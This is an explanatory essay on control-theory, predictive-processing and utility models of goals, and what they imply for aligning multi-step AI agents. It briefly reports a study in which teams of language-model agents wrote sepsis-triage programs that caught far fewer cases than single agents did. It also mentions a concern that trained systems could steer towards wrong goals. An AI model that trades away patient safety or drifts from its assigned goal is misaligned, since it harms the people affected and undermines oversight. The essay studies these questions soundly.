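# Hierarchical control models of goals and what they imply for agent alignment

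## Feedback loops, set points and the goals of AI agents

A hierarchical control model describes an agent as layers of feedback loops. Each loop keeps a sensed quantity near a target, as a thermostat keeps a room near 20 degrees, and the higher loops set the targets of the lower ones. Engineers and psychologists developed such models to explain how people and animals pursue goals. Whether the models also fit AI agents is an open question. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, usually by breaking one goal into smaller ones.

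In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave such a task to teams of language-model agents. Each team had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A manager agent read the request, split it into eight subtasks and handed each one to a coding agent. The request contained two goals: catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The researchers chose the numbers so that no program could meet both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, and those treatments alone brought the average cost to $1,080 per patient. With Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower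 when a team wrote the program than when a single agent did.

Other agents for long tasks have a similar structure. In *OneDayAgent* (2026), a design for everyday requests, the software around the language model splits the request into an ordered list of subtasks. The model has a local objective at each step, while the original request remains the overall aim. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's account of a system in which a lead agent delegates to other agents and writes their instructions. Each of these agents needs an objective and "clear task boundaries". Early versions of the system sometimes started 50 agents for a simple query.

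*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) shows the same thing on a smaller scale in web agents. One task was to find where in Pennsylvania a production called "The Chair" was shot. The natural subgoals are to find the Wikipedia page that identifies the college and then to look the college up on a map. One agent clicked on a 2007 film of the same name at its third step and never recovered. The paper proposes a design in which the model keeps a checklist of subgoals, checks its progress against the list as it works, and plans new actions for the subgoals that remain.

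An AI agent's goal could be a sentence in a prompt, an item on a checklist, a quantity that the agent senses and holds steady, or a score that it tries to maximize. These descriptions lead to different predictions about what the agent will do when it meets an obstacle or when a person tries to correct it.

### One control loop

A control loop senses a variable, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. The target is called the set point, or reference value, and the sensed variable is called the controlled variable. The error is the set point minus the sensed value, and the gain is how much the loop acts for each unit of error. A disturbance is anything outside the loop that pushes the controlled variable.

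Let r be the set point, p the sensed value, o the loop's output, d the disturbance and G the gain. In the simplest case two equations describe the whole arrangement:

o = G(r − p)

p = o + d

The loop acts in proportion to its error, and what it senses is its own output plus the disturbance. Both equations hold at the same moment, so one has to solve them together. Putting G(r − p) in place of o gives p = Gr − Gp + d. Collecting the terms in p gives (1 + G)p = Gr + d, and therefore

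p = (Gr + d) / (1 + G)

Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Control Theory*, derive the same result with extra constants for the sensor, the output and the surroundings, and call it the most important equation in their theory.

Suppose the loop is a heater whose output rises with the error. (A household thermostat only switches on and off, which makes the algebra messier.) The set point is 20 degrees, and d, the temperature the room would have without heating, falls from 10 degrees on a mild evening to 0 overnight.

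| Gain G | Disturbance d | Sensed value p | Error r − p | Output o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 19 | 1 | 9 |
| 9 | 0 | 18 | 2 | 18 |
| 99 | 10 | 19.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 99 | 0 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 19.8 |

When the disturbance falls by 10 degrees, the room cools by 1 degree at a gain of 9 and by a tenth of a degree at a gain of 99. With a heater that had no sensor and stayed at the output of 9 that was right for the evening, the room would have dropped from 19 degrees to 9.

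The room never quite reaches 20, because some error has to remain to keep the heater running. That error is (r − d)/(1 + G), so more gain shrinks it without removing it. The last column of the table shows that the output doubles overnight while the temperature hardly moves. Someone who logged only the weather and the heater would conclude that the weather drives the heater, and might never suspect that the set point of 20 plays any part. Powers, Abbott and colleagues call this the behavioural illusion. Anyone who tries to infer an agent's goal from its actions could make the same mistake.

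The equation describes a loop that has settled, and some loops never do. Bechhoefer (2005), in *Feedback for physicists*, explains that delays limit how much gain a loop can have, because a high-gain loop that acts on old readings overshoots and may start to oscillate. Powers, Clark and McFarland (1960), in *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior*, set stability aside because people are evidently stable already. If they had to design a stable system with many levels themselves, they wrote, "we would give up right here". People who build AI agents can't assume that their systems are already stable.

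### Stacked loops, predictions and utilities

The central idea of perceptual control theory, William Powers's theory that behaviour controls perceptions, is that control loops are layered, with the output of a higher loop fixing the set point of a lower one. Powers, Clark and McFarland describe this output as "not a muscular force, but a goal". Scott Alexander (2017), in *Book Review: Behavior – The Control of Perception*, illustrates the idea with driving. A driver keeps a steady distance from the car in front by speeding up and slowing down with it. On an icy road the driver keeps a longer distance, which can be pictured as a higher loop controlling the risk of an accident by giving the lower loop a new set point.

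Predictive processing is the theory that the brain is a layered model that predicts its sensory inputs and works to reduce prediction error. It can reduce the error by revising the prediction. Active inference, an extension of the theory, adds that the brain can also reduce it through action, by making the prediction come true. On this account, a person who reaches for a cup predicts the feeling of a hand around it, and the arm moves until that feeling arrives. The prediction serves as the set point does in a control loop.

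Much of the writing on AI risk describes an agent by its utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome. The agent tries to maximize the expected value of that number, meaning its probability-weighted average, so it prefers an even chance of 12 or 0, which averages 6, to a certain 5. A heater set to 20 degrees has nothing left to correct once the room reaches that temperature, but an agent whose utility rises with every degree has no comparable stopping point.

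A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because that serves another goal. A subgoal is a goal an agent adopts to reach a higher one. For the web agent, identifying the college is useful only as a step towards the map, so if someone supplied the location, the agent ought to stop searching for the college. Stacked loops give "ought to stop" a mechanical meaning, because a change in the higher loop's output changes the lower loop's set point. It remains unclear what is at the top of the stack. In an AI agent, it could be the user's request or a disposition the model acquired in training.

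Alignment is the project of getting AI systems to pursue what the people responsible for them intend. It includes making agents corrigible, meaning disposed to accept correction or shutdown by those people, and preventing goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal. Subgoals complicate this, because an agent can follow its subgoals faithfully and still fail the person who gave it the task. Wang and colleagues measured how often completing the subgoals coincided with succeeding at the task. About 79% of the runs in which their agent completed every subgoal succeeded. Only about 60% of the successful runs had completed every subgoal, since the agent sometimes found another route. The tasks were ordinary web navigation with no conflict built in, so the mismatch probably reflects imperfect lists of subgoals more than misaligned agents. Even so, completing every subgoal should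 not be taken as proof that the agent did what it was asked.

### From governors to AI alignment

Feedback devices are much older than feedback theory. Bechhoefer notes that regulators of liquid level go back more than 2,000 years and steam-engine governors to the eighteenth century, and that James Clerk Maxwell published an influential analysis of governors in 1868. In 1943, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow extended the idea from machines to purposes, arguing that goal-directed feedback could give purpose a scientific meaning. Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) and the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952) applied the idea to the study of animals and brains.

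The physicists Powers and Clark drew on both books for their 1960 paper with McFarland. Powers set out the full theory in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). In *The Dispute Over Control Theory* (1993), he conceded that the theory was still a minority position and attributed much of the resistance to misunderstanding. Predictive processing came later from neuroscience, chiefly through Karl Friston's work, and the philosopher Andy Clark's *Surfing Uncertainty* (2016) brought it to a wider public.

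A few writers then brought both theories into discussions of AI alignment. The Alignment Forum's entry *Perceptual Control Theory* (2020) lists posts by Richard Kennaway, the pseudonymous Vaniver and Alexander, along with Gordon Seidoh Worley's research agenda on human values. Alexander reviewed Powers's book and Clark's and suggested that the two theories are analogous. Reactions were mixed. *Re SMTM*, a reply to bloggers who had proposed feedback control as a grand unified theory of the brain, finds only an important kernel of truth in the proposal. The Alignment Forum entry is more critical, objecting that Powers's theory "doesn't significantly constrain the space of possible minds".

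These people had little influence on the layered design of today's AI agents. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, traces the split between planner and executor to feudal reinforcement learning, in which a manager learned to assign subgoals to workers. Similar diagrams are therefore not enough to show that the agents are hierarchies of control loops.

### Four tests of a useful model

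A model of goals that fits every possible agent doesn't help us understand any particular one. The same four tests guard against this problem in models based on control loops, predictions and utility functions.

A useful model predicts behaviour under disturbance. Marken's *The Study of Living Control Systems* makes an experiment of the psychologist William James's comparison between iron filings drawn to a magnet and Romeo drawn to Juliet. Both seem to be heading for a goal, but the filings stop at a card placed in front of the magnet, while Romeo climbs a wall placed in his way. Only Romeo varies his path to keep the same end. Many web agents do poorly by this standard. Wang and colleagues found that the most common failure in the Gemini and Gemma models they examined was getting stuck midway and repeating the same few actions. Alexander points out that a defender of the theory can evade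 the test. If Lenin loses his pen and paper and does not make up for it with some other communist activity, the defender can always reply that he was really controlling his social status. The experimenter therefore has to name the controlled variable before disturbing it.

The model should also specify where in the system the goal is held. Powers describes a boiler attendant whose orders are to keep the steam pressure at 300 pounds per square inch. The gauge shows only the actual pressure, so the attendant has to remember the target, which he heard once at the start. An AI agent is in a rather similar position, except that its request usually stays in the text it reads. The set point might be that text, a checklist in the surrounding software, or something in the trained network that the text merely triggers. A model passes only if it specifies one of these as the set point and changing that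 one changes what the agent works towards.

In perceptual control theory, two goals conflict when they demand opposing values of the same variable (Mansell and Huddy, 2020, *Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery*). A person with a phobia may want to get closer to the feared thing to overcome the fear, and further away to stay safe. In the sepsis task, the goals conflict over the number of patients treated. The safety goal requires at least 27 out of 100. The cost goal allows at most 14, since treating 14 patients and discharging 86 costs an average of $990 per patient, and treating one more raises the average to $1,025. Besides showing that the goals are incompatible, a model of goals should predict whether an agent will settle between 14 and 27 and, if so, where.

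The last test is whether the model identifies where to intervene. At a gain of 9, adding a second heater that supplies 5 degrees warms the room by only half a degree, because the loop cuts the first heater's output to compensate. Raising the set point by 5 degrees warms the room by 4.5. Changing a loop's goal is therefore much more effective than pushing directly on the variable it controls. Mansell and Huddy apply the same logic to conflicts between goals, arguing that the change has to happen in the higher system that sets both goals, since strengthening either side only prolongs the conflict. The results of Srinivasan and colleagues are at least compatible with this. Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably bring the teams back to the safety level of a single agent. The most reliable way to restore that level was to have the manager write a safety specification for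 the whole system and give one agent the authority to enforce it.

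## Set points compared with utility functions

Suppose an AI agent runs the heating in an office building and is told to keep the offices at 20 degrees. On the set-point account, its goal is the number 20 together with the temperature reading it compares with that number. If the reading is 18, the agent finds an error of 2 and turns up the heating. It does not need to know how bad 18 degrees is or what else it could have done. On the utility account, its goal is a rule that scores every possible outcome, such as 20 degrees with a small gas bill, 20 degrees with a large one, or 17 degrees with a broken boiler. The agent chooses the plan with the highest expected score.

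A set point is easy to translate into a utility function. Let U = −(r − p)², where r is the set point and p the reading, so that U is zero on target and negative elsewhere. The slope of U at any reading is 2(r − p), or twice the error, so a loop that pushes the temperature in proportion to its error is climbing this curve. But U = −|r − p| also peaks at the set point, and the same loop climbs that curve too. The set point determines where the peak is but not the shape of the curve. The shape usually makes no difference, because the agent only has to know which direction increases U.

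### Selecting and steering

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) argues that people use the word "optimization" for two different processes. Selection tries out options, gets feedback on each and keeps the best. Demski's example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that proposes and scores many solutions in turn, then returns a single answer, which is the only one that counts. Control allows only one attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile flies a single path, and each turn changes which turns remain possible. A later essay, *Control vs Selection*, contrasts the missile with a device that teleports its owner to any point in space and back, so that the owner can find the target by visiting places.

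An observer can measure the improvement from selection by comparing the winning option with one drawn at random. To make the same comparison for the missile, the observer has to imagine flights that never happened, and also has to supply a utility function if the missile doesn't contain one.

Demski was responding to a paper on mesa-optimizers, trained systems that themselves optimize for something. The paper's definition covers only systems that search internally through options. It rightly excludes bottle caps, but it also excludes thermostats, plants and probably guided missiles. Demski worries that a trained system without any such search could still be severely misaligned, because it could steer powerfully towards the wrong thing without planning a betrayal.

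Selection and control are often nested. A chess program has to play one game in which every move matters, so it is a controller, but it chooses each move by searching through many. The search uses the program's model of the game and can be no better than that model. Demski does not claim to have found the exact boundary between selection and control. Perfect feedback can't define selection, because a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Demski also considers that the two words might describe two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

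*On Goal-Models* (Ngo, 2026) builds on the distinction to propose goal-models, an idea Ngo calls inchoate, as an alternative to utility functions. A goal-model is like an agent's world-model, except that it represents how the agent wants things to be rather than how they are. A rocket fixed on a target checks whether it is on course and corrects, without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction. A dancer steers in a similar way while practising or performing, but first had to choose a style and a career, and then a piece to learn. A high-school student who wants to run a major company is so far from the goal that "steering" hardly describes the situation, and has to compare plans by their chances of success. Someone who already runs the company can go back to steering, by keeping it on a stable upward course.

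Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep". The usual utility functions can score almost any possible world, but only from a few simple features, such as the quantities of goods people consume or how well each person's life goes. An architect with a cathedral in mind, for example, has a detailed sense of how its parts should fit together and can tell whether a change brings the building closer to the ideal. But the architect may have no idea whether a 60% chance of one flawed cathedral is better than a 40% chance of another, and Ngo thinks this is the wrong question to ask.

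This is a claim about typical examples. A utility function could depend on how the parts of a cathedral fit together, but it would be very hard to write down. A commenter on *On Goal-Models* compares a goal-model and a utility function to a program and the table of its outputs, which seems right. The goal-model produces the architect's judgements, and one can sometimes extract a ranking from it, at least for a limited range of buildings. If the goal-model is a probability distribution, its log-probabilities are the obvious candidates for utilities. Another commenter gives the decision transformer as an example of a working system without a utility function. It is a network trained to predict how recorded games continue. Given as input that the player eventually wins, it predicts the next action, and it plays decently this way. But it may be unable to provide an estimate of its chance of winning,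 and it does not reliably pick the action most likely to win.

A third commenter disputes the example of the student, arguing that choosing a career is still control in Demski's sense because the student can pursue only one. The dancer's choice would be closer to selection if the dancer learned half a dozen dances, performed them all for a coach and kept the one the coach liked best. Demski's text supports the commenter, since a controller gets only one path. But the student also searches over imagined careers when comparing plans, much like the chess program, and steers only in the real one. The student differs from the rocket in how much the student has to rely on a model of the world.

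### Finding a goal by disturbing it

Perceptual control theory has its own method for discovering an agent's goals, called the test for the controlled variable. According to Mansell and Huddy, before running the test the experimenter needs to know what the subject can sense, how it can affect those perceptions, and what could disturb them.

1. Guess which variable the subject controls.
2. Work out how far a disturbance would move that variable if nothing opposed it.
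3. Apply the disturbance.
4. If the variable moves as far as predicted, reject the guess. If it moves much less, and the subject's own actions account for the difference, keep the guess and try to break it with other disturbances.

When the disturbance d on the heater with a gain of 9 fell from 10 degrees to 0, the reading fell only from 19 to 18, which is consistent with the guess that the heater controls temperature. Its output doubled from 9 to 18, which rules out the guess that it keeps fuel use constant. An experimenter who didn't know the heater's gain G or set point r could calculate both from the same two readings. In the equation p = (Gr + d)/(1 + G), a change in d moves the reading by 1/(1 + G) as much. The 10-degree change in d moved the reading by 1 degree, so G is 9. Substituting this into the equation for the first reading gives 19 = (9r + 10)/10, so r is 20, a temperature the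 room never reached.

A second disturbance refines the guess about which variable the agent controls. If someone holds an ice pack against the thermometer, the agent overheats the offices to bring the reading back up. The controlled variable is therefore the reading, and the office temperature follows it only while the thermometer is accurate.

Experimenters can also estimate people's set points. In *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity*, Parker, Tyson and colleagues (2017) had 20 adults use a joystick to keep a cursor level with a target that moved unpredictably up and down. The controlled variable was the distance between cursor and target. The instruction implied a set point of zero, but the researchers estimated each person's set point from 15 one-minute runs, along with gain, delay and damping. At least a week later, a person's own model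 simulated their movements more accurately than models fitted to other people did. Earlier experiments of this kind had often found set points other than zero, so a person's set point can differ measurably from the one the instruction implies. The fitted model can't explain the difference, because someone who aims 3 pixels too high would produce the same data as someone who sees the cursor 3 pixels too low.

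To infer a utility function by inverse reinforcement learning, a researcher takes an agent's behaviour and a model of its environment and works out which reward would make that behaviour optimal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) note in *General agents contain world models* that optimal behaviour in a single environment does not fully determine the reward. The statistician Leonard Savage's older approach derives both utilities and beliefs from an agent's preferences, provided these satisfy certain axioms of rationality. But Richens and colleagues point out that it may be possible to fit a utility function and a set of beliefs even to an agent that acts at random.

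The test for the controlled variable has the advantages of assuming neither optimal behaviour nor rational preferences and of showing clearly when a guess is wrong. But it only finds variables that somebody thinks to disturb, and it misses goals that the agent lacks the means to pursue. If the boiler is broken, for example, the room cools by the full 10 degrees whatever the set point is. The test also does not show whether the agent would accept 19 degrees in exchange for a much smaller gas bill, because it does not offer the agent that choice.

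### Whether a controller needs a model of its world

The heating loop handles a cold night without a forecast. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, appear to deny that a good controller could work this way. Their theorem concerns a system event S (the weather, say), a regulator's action R and an outcome Z that S and R jointly determine. Regulation succeeds when the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the system event, so it always does the same thing in the same weather.

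To prove this, suppose that in the same weather a regulator sometimes turns its dial to 5 and sometimes to 6, and that the two settings lead to different temperatures. One of those temperatures is at least as common overall as the other. Always choosing the setting that leads to it makes the distribution more lopsided and lowers the entropy, so the original regulator was not optimal. If both settings lead to the same temperature, switching between them is harmless but unnecessary, and the simplest regulator doesn't do it. In *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Alfred Harwood (2024) works through a case with three equally likely events. A regulator that randomizes between two outcomes in one of those events gets one outcome with probability 5/6 and the other with probability 1/6, an entropy of about 0.65 bits. Without the randomizing, the entropy is zero.

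None of this is a model in the ordinary sense. Harwood observes that a regulator that does the same thing in all weather still acts as a function of the weather. Low entropy doesn't guarantee success either, since a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F also achieves low entropy. Conant and Ashby themselves allow that a needlessly complex regulator can be equally successful without being a model.

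It is also unclear whether the theorem covers feedback. In the comments on Harwood's post, Richard Kennaway objects that a room thermostat falls outside the theorem because it senses the outcome, not the weather. Others reply that one can unroll the loop in time, with each reading affecting the next action. Kennaway answers that the unrolled version is still a loop. Conant and Ashby thought their theorem did apply to regulators that act on errors, but considered them "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because an error has to occur before they can act. They preferred the example of a cow in an icy draught, whose skin senses the cold and whose body warms the blood before the blood can cool.

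The internal model principle is a stronger result about feedback. Francis and Wonham (1975) showed in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* that a linear controller can stay stable and on target when the system's parameters change slightly only if it has feedback from the variable it regulates and a model of how the target and disturbance signals change over time.

That model can be very simple. The heater settled below 20 degrees because its output was proportional to its error. Suppose instead that every hour the heater adds half the current error to its previous output. In steady weather the error halves every hour, and the output stops changing only when the error is gone. A component that accumulates error in this way is called an integrator, and Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives it as a familiar example of an internal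 model. It models a constant signal, since the stored output stays the same when there is no error. If the night gets colder by 1 degree every hour, the output has to rise by 1 every hour, which requires a permanent error of 2 degrees. Removing this error as well would take a second integrator, which amounts to a model of steady change.

Wonham also states a version that does not depend on linearity but assumes that regulation is perfect and that the controller receives no outside signal while it is on target. Harwood's post *The Internal Model Principle* explains that such a controller needs a model because, to run by itself and still stay in step with its surroundings, it has to mirror them at some level of detail. A commenter on the post objected that the theorem seems to assume its conclusion. Harwood largely agreed, adding that Wonham takes the assumptions to hold for real controllers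 that are doing their job. The principle is about exact control, however. At a gain of 99, the proportional heater stayed within 0.2 degrees of its target without an integrator.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) cover every good regulator by weakening what "has a model" means. They take a set of acceptable joint states of agent and environment that the pair never leaves. For each internal state of the agent, an observer can then attribute to the agent the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with that internal state in the set. The theorem shows that these attributed beliefs always update consistently as new sensor readings arrive. By this definition, a doorstop has a model, with one internal state and one belief that never changes, and so does a detective who eliminates suspects one by one. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues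 accept that the doorstop's model is trivial and that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent.

For AI agents, the result of Richens and colleagues matters more, because it concerns agents that can pursue many different goals. Suppose such an agent can reach goals made of up to n subgoals in sequence, and that its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then anyone who can give it goals and watch its actions can estimate the probability P of any transition in its environment, with an error of at most

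√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.075 when n is 101 and about 0.0075 when n is 10,001. The method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose we want to know how often shutting a valve leaves the building below 18 degrees by morning. The agent can start with action a, and succeed if this happens at most k times in a series of trials, or start with action b, and succeed if it happens more than k times. Its first action shows which result is more likely. Raising k until the agent switches actions reveals the typical count, and hence the probability. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

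The main theorem does not extend to goals that an agent must reach on the very next step. A second theorem in the paper shows that an agent can be optimal at such goals even if its behaviour gives no information about these probabilities. The main theorem also doesn't apply to the heating loop, for the simpler reason that the loop has only one goal. It does apply to an agent that handles many long tasks, but it does not establish that the agent uses the model to plan.

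*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their world, as long as δ is below one half. However, the theorem requires goals about the true state of the world. An agent whose goals are about its observations can be optimal without knowing the world behind them. Perceptual control theory describes all goals as goals about perceptions, so this exception applies to it. A commenter on Harwood's post about the good regulator theorem gives the example of a robot that works out its position from the turning of its wheels. Someone pointed out in reply that such a robot controls its estimated position, not its real one, which matters if the estimate drifts.

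### Where a set point is not enough

A set point doesn't determine how an agent should choose between gambles. Suppose the office's set point is 20 degrees, but its old boiler can only manage 18 this winter. A new one has an even chance of holding 20 and an even chance of managing only 17. If utility is minus the size of the error, the old boiler scores −2 and the new one averages −1.5, so the agent should replace it. If utility is minus the square of the error, the scores are −4 and −4.5, so the agent should keep it, even though the set point is the same. Ngo may be right that an architect can refuse to answer such questions, but an agent in charge of a boiler can't, because doing nothing means keeping the old one, and either choice reflects some attitude to risk.

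One-off choices cause a related difficulty. A control loop responds to errors after they occur, but by the time the agent discovers on a cold night that its boiler is bad, it has already bought it. The agent could instead imagine a winter with each boiler and pick the one that keeps the temperature closest to 20 degrees. It would then be selecting between options, using the set point to score them. This works while temperature is all that matters. If the boilers also differ in price and noise, the agent has to decide how many degrees of error are worth a thousand dollars, and a list of set points doesn't include such exchange rates. Adding them brings the agent most of the way to a utility function.

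Some goals, such as "make the gas bill as small as possible", have no natural stopping value. One could set the target at zero, but the error would never disappear while the building needs gas, so the controller would keep pushing as hard as it can and in practice become a maximizer. Ngo's example of a chief executive suggests a better translation, which is to control a rate of change. A company has no correct size, but it can overshoot a target of 5% growth a year. This changes the goal, since a maximizer would not slow down at 6%, but it doesn't settle whether such targets are safer.

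Distant goals are the hardest case. Suppose the agent has ten years to make the building carbon neutral. Tonight's error is large and will be just as large tomorrow whatever the agent does, so the agent can't use it to tell which action would help. It has to search through plans using a model of the world. Ngo suggests that for people the standards used in such a search come from another control process, which keeps a person's self-image steady. The search still requires predicting which plans will work. Once the agent has chosen a plan, it can again steer towards targets near enough to measure, such as cutting the building's heat loss by a fifth before next winter.

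## How higher goals set the targets of lower ones

An agent needs a way to derive smaller goals, such as cutting a building's heat loss by a fifth, from the larger goals they serve. In perceptual control theory, a higher loop determines the set point of the loop below it, and only the lowest loops drive muscles or motors.

*The Take Control Course* (Morris, Mansell and McEvoy, 2016) gives the example of someone who wants to be successful and therefore aims to meet deadlines at work. To meet them, the person aims to stay late on an important project, and so on down to the movements of the hands. Many psychologists describe the mind as a hierarchy, but Morris and colleagues argue that only perceptual control theory connects the levels in this way.

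A higher loop gives a lower loop a target, or set point, rather than dictating its action. If a driver's higher loop sets a speed, the lower loop presses the pedal harder on the way up a hill, and the higher loop needs no information about the hill. If it set a pedal position instead, the car would slow on every hill. Moore (2016), in *PCT and Beyond*, compares Powers's hierarchy with the subsumption architecture, a 1980s robot design in which the layers run more or less independently and a higher layer can override a lower one. An overridden layer stops doing its job, whereas a loop with a new set point keeps correcting errors.

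### Powers's levels

Powers proposed nine levels of perception in his 1973 book, which Moore lists from lowest to highest. Driving a car provides an example of each.

| Level | A perception while driving |
|---|---|
| Intensity | How bright the dashboard is |
| Sensation | The red of a brake light |
| Configuration | The shape of the car ahead |
| Transition | How fast that shape is growing |
| Sequence | Mirror, signal, turn |
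| Relationship | Being behind the other car and inside the lane |
| Program | Taking the bridge if the tunnel is closed |
| Principle | Driving considerately |
| System concept | Being a responsible person |

By the 1990s, Powers's hierarchy had eleven levels. Mansell and Huddy report that he arrived at them through detailed introspection, which is a reasonable way to propose levels but a poor way to settle how many there are. The order of the levels is easier to test than their number.

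Marken, Mansell and Khatib (2013), in *Motor Control as the Control of Perception*, tested how well people control their perceptions of shape, motion and sequence. Sixteen students watched circles or squares of changing size jump around a screen. In different trials they had to keep the shape a circle, keep the motion clockwise, or keep the sizes in the order small, medium, large. Whenever the computer disturbed the display, they could correct it by pressing the mouse button once. At 50 milliseconds per frame, the 14 students in the analysis controlled shape better than motion, and motion better than sequence. Control of sequence improved significantly only when the time per frame increased from 200 to 450 milliseconds.

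All three tasks required the same button press, so the commands sent to the muscles should not have made one task harder than another. Marken and colleagues conclude that the delay arises as simple perceptions combine into complex ones. The result fits Powers's order, but any theory in which people have to notice a change before they respond would predict much the same, because a change in a sequence can't be detected from a single frame.

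How a higher goal sets a lower one's target is less clear, at least at the abstract levels. A loop that controls speed can take its set point as a number, but the goal of "being successful" doesn't specify how many hours to stay late at work. Powers suggested that set points are recordings of past perceptions. On this account, as Moore describes it, the higher loop's output acts as an address that retrieves a memory, and the lower loop acts until the present perception matches that memory. If the memory goes back up the hierarchy instead of serving as a target, the person imagines the result without acting. Powers thought people might plan this way.

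The address still has to be the right one, and the error doesn't always show which one that is. Moore gives the example of someone facing a panel of unmarked light switches. One part of the room is too dark, but this doesn't show which switch to press, so the person can only try switches at random and remember what worked. A thermostat avoids the problem because "too cold" always means "more heat". Someone who feels unsuccessful is more like the person at the switches, because the feeling doesn't show whether to stay later at work or change jobs. Moore argues that when trying things out is slow or costly, the controller does better to search through predicted consequences first. So at the higher levels the theory needs the same search and model of the world that the heating agent needed for distant goals.

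### Two loops and a 20-metre move

At the lower levels one can work out exactly how two loops fit together. Suppose a trolley has to roll 20 metres along a track and stop. Let x be its position, v its speed and r the position set point. The higher loop multiplies the position error by a gain K1, which gives a target speed of K1(r − x). The lower loop compares that target with the actual speed and accelerates the trolley in proportion to the difference, with a gain of K2:

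x' = v

v' = K2(K1(r − x) − v)

The prime marks a rate of change per second. If K1 is 0.1, the speed target is 2 metres per second at the start, 1 metre per second at the halfway point and zero at the end. So the lower loop's set point changes throughout the journey, while the higher loop's stays at 20.

If K2 is also 0.1, the trolley reaches the 20-metre mark after about 24 seconds. The speed target there is zero, but the trolley is still moving at 0.6 metres per second because the lower loop has been slow to brake. It rolls on to about 23.3 metres, an overshoot of 16%, before coming back.

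To find out when this happens, let e be the position error, r − x. Since r is constant, e' = −v, and the two equations combine into one:

e'' + K2e' + K1K2e = 0

The solutions consist of terms of the form exp(−λt), where λ² − K2λ + K1K2 = 0, and so

λ = (K2 ± √(K2² − 4K1K2)) / 2

If K2 is less than 4K1, the quantity under the root is negative, which means that the error oscillates and the trolley overshoots. If K2 is greater than 4K1, there are two positive values of λ. Call the smaller one a and the larger one b. For a trolley that starts at rest with an error of E,

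e = E(b exp(−at) − a exp(−bt)) / (b − a)

Since b is larger than a, and exp(−at) shrinks more slowly than exp(−bt), the first term in the brackets is always larger than the second. The error never changes sign, so the trolley never passes the mark. It also doesn't overshoot in the borderline case where K2 is exactly 4K1. With K1 fixed at 0.1, the overshoot on a 20-metre move depends on K2 as follows.

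| K2 | K2 ÷ K1 | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 6.1 m |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 m |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.9 m |
| 0.4 | 4 | none |

The speed loop removes about 63% of a speed error in 1/K2 seconds. If the speed always matched its target, the position loop would remove the same share of a position error in 1/K1 seconds. The condition K2 ≥ 4K1 therefore means the lower loop has to respond at least four times as fast as the higher one. The factor of four is specific to this trolley, but engineers who stack control loops usually make the lower loops faster than the higher ones. A higher loop that changes its output faster than the lower loop can follow makes new corrections before the results of earlier ones have arrived. A manager agent would probably run into similar trouble if it rewrote its instructions every minute for a coding agent that needed an hour to carry them out.

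A lower loop can also miss its set point permanently while the higher loop gets close to its own. Suppose K2 is 0.4 and a headwind slows the trolley by 0.04 metres per second every second. The trolley comes to rest 1 metre short of the mark. The speed target there is 0.1 metres per second and the actual speed is zero, so the lower loop keeps pushing with 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, which exactly cancels the wind. An observer who could read only the lower set point would think that the trolley was supposed to be moving slowly forward and was failing, even though it has already covered 95% of the distance to the mark.

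### Tracking tasks

Mansell and Huddy describe an early study in which people used two handles to control the distance between two lines on a screen. The movements of a two-level model correlated with people's movements at close to r = .99. They acknowledge that this shows a hierarchical model can reproduce people's movements, but not that it describes people better than a single-level model would.

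Their research group then had twenty-four people track a moving target with a cursor, and fitted two models to each person's tracking. One model had a single control loop for position. The other had two levels, like the trolley, with the distance to the target setting a reference value for the cursor's speed. The two-level model fitted better when the target moved in a regular wave, but the two models did about equally well when it moved less predictably.

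The advantage might come from information about speed and have little to do with levels. In *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control*, Parker, Weightman and colleagues (2020) had 28 people track regular and irregular targets. The cursor lagged behind the irregular target by an average of 221 milliseconds, but behind the regular one by only 54. Since people need at least 100 milliseconds or so to respond to what they see, they must have been anticipating the regular target. The researchers then gave a single control loop the target's speed as well as its position, so that it steered towards where the target was about to be. This improved the loop's fit to people's tracking of regular targets at delays above 170 milliseconds, but made little difference for irregular targets at realistic delays. A single loop with information about speed thus shows the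 same pattern as the two-level model.

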